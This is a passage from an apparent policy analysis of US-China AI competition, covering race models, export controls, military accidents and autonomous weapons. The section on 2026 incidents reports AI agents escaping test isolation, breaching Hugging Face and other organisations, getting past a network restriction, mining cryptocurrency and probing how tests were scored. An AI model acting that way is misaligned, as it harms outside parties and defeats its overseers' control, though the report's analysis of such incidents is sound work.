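In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model how a state in this position behaves. Two states play over many periods and can wait until they understand the technology better, whereas the teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues choose their level of safety only once.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It then chooses whether to deploy the technology and in what form. A state at level 2 can use the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version, which it barely understands. Deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. A more capable version is more likely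 both to win and to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win with no risk of disaster.

The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is again enmity. A disaster gives both states −1. The researchers assume that e is less than 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

It takes very little enmity to end mutual patience. Suppose two states are tied at level 2 and both plan to wait for mastery. Each will lose half the time, so its average payoff is −e/2. One of them considers deploying the weaker version once. That has a probability p of ending the race, including a probability d of ending it in disaster. With probability p, the state escapes its expected loss of e/2. With probability d, it loses 1 instead. Deploying therefore pays when

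p × e/2 > d, or pe > 2d.

If p is 10 percent and d is 1 percent, both states wait when e is 0.2 or less, and neither waits when e is 0.3.

When one state is behind, it waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak to have much chance of winning. The leader then uses the weaker version or none at all, and the shared risk is lower than in a tie. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard deploys the version it barely understands, because it expects to lose if it waits. The leader may then deploy earlier or in a riskier form, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because at level 2 it can get the same performance from a version it understands.

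Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are level near the end have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and runners far behind give up. A runner slightly behind can still win, but only by cheating.

The result also holds if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, or if there are more than two states. It is less certain that the result applies to the United States and China. Each state in the model knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is, whereas American estimates of the gap range from a few months to more than a year. The race in the model also ends with one clear winner, which may be true of a race for superintelligence but is hardly true of one for drones. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players who fell behind took more risks, supports the result only weakly.

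### An illustration of the dangerous middle

Some invented numbers show why the danger can be greatest when a state is moderately far behind its rival. Cutting corners adds 20 percentage points to the risk of disaster for each of three states, but it improves their chances of winning by different amounts. In the first case, losing to the rival does 1 unit of harm. A disaster also does 1 unit of harm, which is added to whatever the state gains or loses from the race. An accidental war that leaves one side dominant would be an example.

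| Position | Chance of winning with care | Chance when cutting corners | Benefit from better odds | Cost of added risk | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant laggard | 2% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Close laggard | 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Equal | 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Only a close laggard gains by cutting corners. A distant laggard that does so more than triples its chance of winning, but the chance is still too small to justify the danger. An equal rival has a good chance without cutting corners. Pushing an equal rival back until it is a close laggard would therefore create a 20 percent risk that both sides share, and pushing it further back would remove that risk.

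The answer changes if a disaster leaves no winner, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. A disaster then prevents the rival's victory too, so a state that hates losing fears a disaster less. Cutting corners benefits the close laggard if e is above 0.4, the equal if e is above 0.67 and the distant laggard if e is above 0.8. At e = 0.5, the close laggard is again the only one that cuts corners. Near e = 1, all three do, and no distance between the rivals makes the race safe.

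A value of e that high may be realistic, though it sounds extreme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

### When safer technology raises the danger

Washington may not be able to offset the danger by helping to make everyone's AI safer. In the model, safety improvements may lead states to adopt a version of AI they had been avoiding, and this risk compensation can more than cancel the improvement.

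In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and a careful deployment has a 5 percent chance of disaster. If the most capable version has more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, neither state uses it. Both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use the careful version. If the most capable version's chance of disaster is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most capable version they have.

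In that example, research that makes the most capable version safer can leave both states in more danger. The total probability of disaster is about 4 percent when that version has a 21 percent chance of disaster, but about 17 percent when research has cut that chance to 16 percent. Even if research cut it to 5 percent, as safe as the careful version, the total would still be about 5 percent, slightly higher than without the research.

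The more hostile the rivals, the less of a problem this is, because they are more likely to be using the riskiest version already, in which case making it safer can only help. The worry applies mainly to states that are still holding back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share results until the improvement is large, or work first on making less powerful versions safe, so that states have an alternative to the riskiest one. They do not conclude that rivals should stop safety research or keep it secret.

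### When controls and catching up harm both sides

In the model, chip controls are useful at moderate enmity. A laggard that would not gamble anyway is safest when it stays behind, because the danger begins when it catches up and both states deploy. Chinese spending to close the gap would then raise the risk for China as well as the United States.

When enmity is high, the effect of export controls depends on how far behind the laggard starts. Controls that keep a distant laggard far behind still help both sides, because a state that far behind has no gamble worth taking. Controls that turn an equal into a close laggard harm both sides. Spending by the laggard is dangerous when it brings a distant state within reach of winning, but it can make both sides safer when it lets a close laggard catch up with the leader. China's spending might therefore make the race more dangerous for some years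 before making it safer.

Partly effective export controls are a particular worry because they could leave China both capable and resentful, a combination that is dangerous in the model. Chinese developers may stay close behind through rented computing, smuggling and distillation, while the restrictions may persuade Chinese leaders that the United States means to keep them behind. China's Commerce Ministry already accuses Washington of seeking to monopolise AI and has threatened countermeasures. Strict controls, or none, might be safer.

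The model assumes that both states learn at the same rate, but chip controls are meant to slow only one of them. Including this effect would strengthen the warning, because a laggard that expects to fall further behind gains less by waiting and so has more reason to gamble now. This resembles the old incentive for preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its position gets worse. The laggard could also turn to sabotage.

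Stafford and colleagues warn against taking any of this as a reason to manipulate the gap between rivals. They think reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy a particularly risky technology at all, may be more effective.

### The case for a longer lead

Supporters of controls can accept all this and still argue for keeping China further behind. A longer lead gives the leader time to test its systems before it has to deploy them, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Fewer chips might also make Chinese AI too weak to be worth the risk of deploying. The model implies that the shared risk is often lowest when a laggard has little chance of winning even if it skimps on safety. On this view, the problem with the present controls is that chips still reach China, and the November 2026 rule is an improvement.

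Bessent argues that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models for cyberattacks, and that an American lead is the best defence. Better American models could help find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploit them, whether or not anyone wins a race to superintelligence.

These are good arguments, but they hold only if the leading country spends the time it gains on safety. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though he may have been bargaining with Beijing, and laboratories can test their models carefully without a presidential order.

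A longer lead also delays the danger from the follower's AI but does not remove it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower whose progress comes partly from technology that spreads from the leader. The follower's AI poses no danger of catastrophe until it passes a certain level of capability. After that, it becomes a separate source of global catastrophe, because nothing in the baseline model makes the follower match its pace to its safety research. The follower also keeps developing its AI after the leader has finished. The extra time helps against this danger only if the follower learns about safety in the meantime, for instance from research the leader publishes, or if the leader uses its victory to make the follower stop.

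The disagreement depends on facts that people could partly establish. The most important is whether a rushed Chinese system would have a real chance of changing who wins. A new drone is unlikely to change that, but superintelligence could, so this danger is much greater if the two countries are racing for superintelligence.

It would also help to know whether American laboratories and armed forces test new systems for longer when their lead grows. That would make the case for controls much stronger, but most of the case would fail if they released systems just as fast. The PLA's contract notices could show whether it is skipping tests, at least in unclassified work. The performance of Chinese models after November 2026 should give some idea of what the new rule achieves. Enmity will be the hardest to judge, because each government has reasons to exaggerate it.

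The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Controls aimed narrowly at military uses would probably provoke less hostility than a broad effort to hold back Chinese AI. But many military uses need only a few chips, so narrow controls are harder to enforce.

### Sharing some technology in return for restraint

If a frustrated laggard is dangerous, the leader could offer it benefits it would not want to lose. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing one powerful technology and the leader shares others. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get this help in return.

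In the model, two states do research that brings useful discoveries but sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. One of the discoveries will turn out to be "transformative AI" and decide the race, but nobody knows which one. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently.

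The leader gets to be first, while the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for the research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments, and it shares only technology it has already tried.

The leader cannot simply pay the laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard is too far behind to matter, and the laggard can foresee this. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

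The size of the gap also affects whether a deal is possible. If early discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up or accept a deal. If they bring larger benefits, the laggard always has a reason to do research, and a deal may be possible only within a middle range of gaps. In one example with high stakes, both states keep the bargain if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing and accept the risk. A middling gap can be the most dangerous when there is no bargain and also the only one at which a bargain works, but these results come from two models that differ too much to tell whether the gap is the same in both.

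Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs to observe the other perfectly. A little secret research by the laggard might even help, because it makes the deal more attractive to the laggard without threatening the leader much. Cheating on a large scale would require hiring and equipment that the leader would probably notice. This is encouraging because military software would be hard to inspect, but it assumes the rivals can tell a little research from a lot.

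The nuclear record gives the idea some support. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, although American protection also persuaded several allies not to. Critics say civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons. The problem is worse with AI, since a model shared for medical research might also help with military planning.

China would find it hardest to accept that the United States gets the decisive technology first. A state might agree to that if it thought its own chances were poor, or if it trusted the winner to treat it decently. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up within a year or two have little reason to accept, and American leaders who believe they are 18 months ahead may see no need to make an offer. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

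His decision to sell H200s did share older technology with a rival, much as the bargain would require. But China is not known to have promised any restraint in AI research in return, and it has ordered few of the chips. To trade technology for restraint, Washington would have to offer something Chinese companies need more than a second-best chip.

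## Accidents that strike the side in the lead

The leader in a new technology usually uses it earlier and more widely than its rivals do. It therefore tends to discover the faults first, often through accidents, and its rivals can learn from them. Widening the lead does not remove this danger, because the leader's own systems cause it.

### Why superiority is not the same as security

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, set out the problem in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). A threat of retaliation only works on someone who is deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent a mistake. Danzig still did not want the United States to give up its lead, and he accepted that military superiority helps to deter enemies.

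Danzig then argued that mistakes were to be expected because AI, autonomous systems and synthetic biology are complex and opaque, and interact in ways nobody has seen before. Judging by experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, he thought American security agencies would lose control of what they had created "on a number of occasions".

New technology nearly always spreads soon after its invention, so other countries would copy or steal what the United States built. Each new user adds more systems that can fail or interact badly, and Danzig expected many of these users to care less about safety than the United States and to spend less on it. Their accidents could also harm Americans, since computer viruses and pathogens can cross borders. He concluded that progress towards superiority would probably increase the risk of losing control.

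He also admitted that nobody can reliably estimate that risk. So although Danzig gives good reasons to think that a lead makes accidents more likely, he doesn't show that this outweighs the lower chance of an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lead cuts the yearly chance of a serious attack from 3 to 1 percent. If it also raises the chance of an equally serious accident from 1 to 2 percent, the total danger falls from about 4 to 3 percent, and the lead is worth having. If the chance of an accident rises to 4 percent instead, the total rises to about 5 percent.

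### Humans in the loop, and help for opponents

Armed forces usually answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person with the final say before a weapon fires. Danzig thought this safeguard "of little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, explains that few commanders now see the battlefield directly. Most rely on what computers assemble from radar, sonar and satellites, so they can't independently check a computer's advice. If software wrongly blamed Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid, an official could think hard about whether to retaliate and still hit the wrong country.

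People also tend to trust a machine too much, even when other information contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this tendency can erode a person's ability to control an AI system.

Formal authority is also of little help if nobody can change the plan in time. In 1914 the German Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France. His generals told him he could not, because altering the mobilisation plan would throw the army into chaos.

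Danzig wanted the armed forces to prepare for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and to design systems from the start so that people could contain failures and recover from them. He thought adding such protection after a country had come to depend on a technology would be extremely costly, and perhaps impossible. He also reproduced a checklist from Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Before starting a programme, Matheny asked how quickly a rival could turn the technology into a weapon and whether the United States would regret having developed it if it leaked. He also asked how foreign intelligence might misinterpret the work, a practical example of the security dilemma.

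Danzig's most demanding advice was to help opponents avoid accidents through agreed reporting systems, shared controls and common emergency plans, because a rival's accident may harm the United States. He pointed to the Cold War, when hotlines and inspections made nuclear weapons somewhat less dangerous, even though negotiations were slow and the results imperfect.

Warning a rival that an accident has happened is easier to justify than sharing a technical improvement. The improvement might make the rival's weapon more usable, which is the problem of risk compensation again, while a warning gives away much less. The incident channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 is for warnings of this kind.

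### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called this a substantial success. But Patriot batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American aircrew fired on a Patriot battery they had mistaken for an enemy one.

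The first aircraft was a British Tornado. The Patriot's computer classified it as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft as friendly, and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to the Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the second accident. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Electromagnetic interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But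 the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order was in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the target and found a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars. The Patriot also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

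The board estimated that about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights created millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. Even a very accurate system makes mistakes at that scale. A system that was wrong once in a million sightings would still produce two false targets in two million.

The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s anti-ballistic missile system that the Army built for nuclear war. Before 1984, Hawley helped show that this mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. Then the Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army overconfident. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the Army cut crews' training and experience. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles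 had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission. This made another such accident much less likely, but units often can't get permission in time to stop a ballistic missile. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer. But by 2017, Hawley had seen no substantial increase in the length of training, and crews were still making similar mistakes in tests.

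The shootdowns support Danzig's first two steps. The United States and its allies were far stronger than Iraq, but that strength did not protect three of their own aircrew. The shootdowns also support his doubts about human control. The general in charge of Army air defence asked how anyone could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Patriot accidents are much weaker evidence against racing. The system had been in service for 19 years, and nobody was rushing it into the field to beat a competitor. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to decisions that developers make long before a battle, often with little input from the soldiers who will use the software. If that is the cause, slowing down helps only when developers use the extra time to listen to those soldiers. Switching off the automation was not a good answer either, because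 ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. Hawley supported a high level of automation against large missile attacks.

### The American cyber tool that rivals used in 2017

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had a powerful hacking tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Some officials worried about the damage it could do if it leaked and discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. The agency kept using the tool for more than five years, according to former employees quoted in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*.

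A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then stole it. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published the tool a month later, and within another month attackers had used a modified version.

That attack, known as WannaCry, began on 12 May. It locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanded payment to release them. A security researcher stopped it that evening by activating a kill switch. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts. Health officials estimated that the trusts had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and in five areas emergency patients had to travel further. The health department did not know how much the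 disruption had cost. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

The Russian military launched a second attack, NotPetya, in June. It targeted Ukraine but spread to about 200,000 computers worldwide through a flaw that the leak of NSA tools had made public, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). The Danish shipping company Maersk spent roughly $300 million on recovery. The attack also hit American companies, including the food manufacturer Mondelez. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports a security firm's estimate that Ukraine suffered 80 percent of the damage.

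The case largely fits the part of Danzig's argument about rivals, although the tool was slow to spread. The NSA had used it for more than five years before the leak. Once the Shadow Brokers published it, though, two of America's adversaries used it within three months, with little regard for bystanders. But the theft and the attacks were deliberate, so this was a failure to keep control of a weapon, not an accident in the ordinary sense. Also, most of the known damage was outside the United States. Outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA's five years of spying were worth the eventual harm, because the agency has not disclosed what it learned.

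According to the International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Unlike a missile, the stolen code could be made harmless with a software patch, which Microsoft had released two months before WannaCry. Every infected health organisation in England was running either unpatched Windows or a version too old for normal support. Inspectors had assessed the cyber-security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

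Afterwards, health officials told every trust to act on 39 outstanding security alerts. In November 2017 the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for their own use. But the NSA still cannot have Microsoft repair American computers without also protecting the foreign ones it wants to enter.

Danzig's later advice has a similar conflict. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, he urged the Pentagon to move faster because AI gives the first mover an advantage that is "significant but perishable". A country that uses AI to repair its software before rivals can attack it is much safer, and its rivals lose only a chance to attack. This is a good argument for speed, consistent with what he wrote in 2018. But he also saw a huge advantage in being first to plant means of attack in an opponent's software.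 An opponent that found one could study and reuse it, as others did with EternalBlue.

### AI agents that left their tests in 2026

In 2026, agents from leading American AI laboratories reached outside systems without authorisation several times, including systems at the AI company Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task largely by itself.

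Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, suffered the largest known attack from 11 to 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, published an independent investigation that found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

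On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

These accidents involved civilian systems, so they are weak evidence of how reliable military drones are. But they show how a lead can turn a small mistake into a serious one. If a laboratory fails to seal off a test, a weak agent will probably do no harm because it can't break into anything. A very capable agent, given the same mistake, can harm a company that never agreed to take part. The leading developers are therefore likely to have such accidents first. They also run more agents and more hacking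 tests than most, so the incidents do not prove that their precautions were worse than other developers'.

The accidents also complicate the rule that a lead improves safety. In the race models, time spent on testing only reduces the danger, but in these accidents the tests themselves caused the harm. Laboratories still need to test for dangerous abilities, since customers would otherwise discover them, but the tests need strong safeguards.

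A similar accident in a military network would be harder to contain politically. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. If an American military agent broke into a Chinese command system, Beijing might have to decide how to respond before Washington knew what had happened.

### Whether Chinese developers have had similar accidents

At least one Chinese developer has reported a milder case. *Let It Flow*, a technical report from late 2025 by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes an agent called ROME that opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer during training and diverted some of the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's cloud security system flagged the activity. The known harm was to the company itself, and no Chinese developer has publicly reported a break-in comparable to the one at Hugging Face.

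Better safety is probably not the main reason, since ROME went wrong in a similar way. Secrecy could explain part of the difference. Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cyber-security incidents to the authorities, but the public does not necessarily hear of them. American disclosure was not immediate either. Anthropic's first incidents took place in April and became public at the end of July.

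Secrecy can't fully explain the short list of Chinese accidents, because a foreign victim could still announce an attack, as Hugging Face did before anyone had identified the attacker. The victim might blame human hackers, though, and nobody would learn that an AI agent had been responsible. Chinese agents may also have caused less damage because they were less capable or developers ran fewer of them. The public record doesn't show which of these explanations are right, so the short list is poor evidence that Chinese AI is safer.

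### Whether a leader would stop with a rival close behind

The American laboratories stopped some of their work after the accidents. The table lists what they stopped between August and September 2026, and draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Laboratory | What it stopped | Date | Duration |
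|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this type | On hold in August | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External hacking tests and some higher-risk training | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | By 25 September | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
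| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Shelved |

The broad pause in September followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

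OpenAI held back a finished model, which costs a company revenue, although no law forced it to. The laboratories also stopped parts of their work that outsiders could hardly have monitored. These decisions are the best evidence that a leader can give up some of its lead for safety. If a Chinese developer had been in front, it might not have stopped, or told anyone why it should.

But the pauses came after the accidents, and the August ones were short. Two weeks is about 6 percent of the eight-month lead that CAISI measured in April, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. A laboratory can pause like this without much risk to its position.

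Anthropic's policy suggests that the size of the lead matters. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead, but it also means Anthropic would be least willing to stop when the race was closest.

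The summer's events partly suggest the opposite. OpenAI paused even though its nearest competitors were other American laboratories, including Anthropic, so a few weeks' restraint is evidently possible even in a close commercial race. But Anthropic was dealing with its own accidents at the time, which gave OpenAI less reason to fear that Anthropic would race ahead. American laboratories also presumably consider one another's success much less of a disaster than Washington would consider China's.

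A leader with a hostile rival close behind may instead rush its own technology into use, as *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes. A government that feared losing its lead could also pressure a company that wanted to pause, much as Hegseth has already threatened to force Anthropic to supply its model on his terms.

Nobody has yet seen a leading laboratory make this choice with a Chinese developer only weeks behind. A better test than the pauses of 2026 would be whether an American laboratory still withheld an unreliable model after a Chinese company released an equally capable one.

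## Autonomous weapons and the time left for human decisions

A warship's crew has much less time to decide whether to fire than an AI laboratory has to decide whether a model is fit for release, which can take weeks. A missile that flies just above the waves appears over the horizon about 30 kilometres away. It reaches the ship in about 100 seconds if it flies just below the speed of sound, or about 30 seconds at three times the speed of sound. Navies have therefore let machines shoot at incoming missiles for decades. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and fire on a missile by itself.

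The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Phalanx gun does this, but only to defend the ship it is mounted on. The United States and China are now interested in autonomous weapons that go out and attack.

### American plans for a faster force

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy calls for an AI-first force "across all components, from front to back", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He blamed a risk-averse culture for slowing innovation, according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI, drones and space*. His remedies include seven "pace-setting" AI projects, each with one accountable owner and monthly reports, according to The Rio Times' *Inside America's $1.5T A.I. War Plan*. He also promised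 quarterly mock battles to test new tactics, including AI-coordinated swarms. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He said the lesson from Ukraine was that an army needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*).

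The command does not fully exist yet. In a memo of 30 November, the leaders of the team setting it up wrote that its mission had official approval. They planned to name a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A command of this kind needs legislation, but they noted that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

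Part of the new command's mission is "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on defence than the United States spends on attack. That mostly requires buying cheap drones in large numbers, many of which will still have human pilots. The command is therefore weak evidence that machines will soon choose targets, and the rules on targeting are a better guide.

### What the American rules require

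Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012, and the Biden administration rewrote it in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, a phrase quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Defensive systems like Phalanx, which an operator monitors and can stop, are exempt from that review.

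On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and leaves commanders accountable for how they use them. It does not specify how much human judgment is appropriate, so the update could keep or remove the most important phrase in the directive.

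The armed forces had already revised their doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Previously, a human initiated an action. The revised doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of future war, and rivals' progress in AI, may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

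A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine does not necessarily contradict this, because it describes a possible future rather than current practice. That future depends partly on what American planners think China is doing.

A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives some evidence of how closely programmes follow existing guidelines. It covered officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Six had identified risks in operational use, though that may be a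 good sign, because a careless team would not have looked. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

### What China says and what it has shown

Chinese strategists write of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is as central as computers and networks were to the previous generation of forces. Official texts cover the idea only briefly. China's 2019 defence white paper placed intelligent warfare "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Qi (2026), a scholar at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the PLA is to be "basically modernized" by 2035.

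At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, two types of very large underwater drone and four-legged robots. It had also shown armed "robot wolves" at an exercise that year, according to the Kroc Institute. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that a single soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones, a claim nobody outside China can confirm. A parade or demonstration, Chinese or American, shows outsiders that the vehicles exist, but not whether a drone would choose its own target or wait for a person to choose one.

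China has no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Qi calls its approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" than the American one, but his examples are diplomatic papers addressed to all countries, none of which binds Chinese commanders. At the United Nations, China has called for a ban on autonomous weapons but has defined them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper, its diplomats said the basic characteristics of such weapons include being impossible to stop once started and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. An army is unlikely to want a weapon like that, so the ban would still allow nearly everything in the Beijing parade.

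In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he does not name China or give evidence. Qi presents Beijing's calls for human control as official policy without showing how the PLA carries them out. Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in military AI in November 2026, but an American planner still can't tell whether the person supervising a Chinese system has minutes or only seconds to make a decision.

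### How speed becomes escalation

Suppose American drones and software can find a Chinese missile battery and strike it within two minutes, but the battery's commander needs five minutes to consult headquarters. If he waits for an answer, he will probably lose the battery, so he lets software fire as soon as it detects the drones. American planners learn of this and conclude that their drones will not survive unless they too can fire without waiting for permission.

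Autonomous weapons could exchange fire even if neither side had acted recklessly. If a drone drifted off course in a storm, Chinese software could treat it as the start of an attack and shoot, and American software could then classify the shot as hostile and destroy the launcher. Both programs would have worked as their designers intended. Each side's engineers would have tested their program only against a guess about the other side's software, because no military will share its software with a rival.

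In a harmless example from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a textbook about flies. One program charged 0.9983 times the rival's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times. Either rule is sensible against a human seller, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, and it passed $23 million before anyone noticed. Richardson's equations become unstable for the same reason, when each side's reaction increases the other's faster than anything restrains it.

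Financial exchanges can pause trading when automated programs push prices down too fast. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes. The main futures exchange automatically halted trading in one contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange could do this because everyone trading the contract had to use it. No comparable authority can halt both the American and Chinese armed forces.

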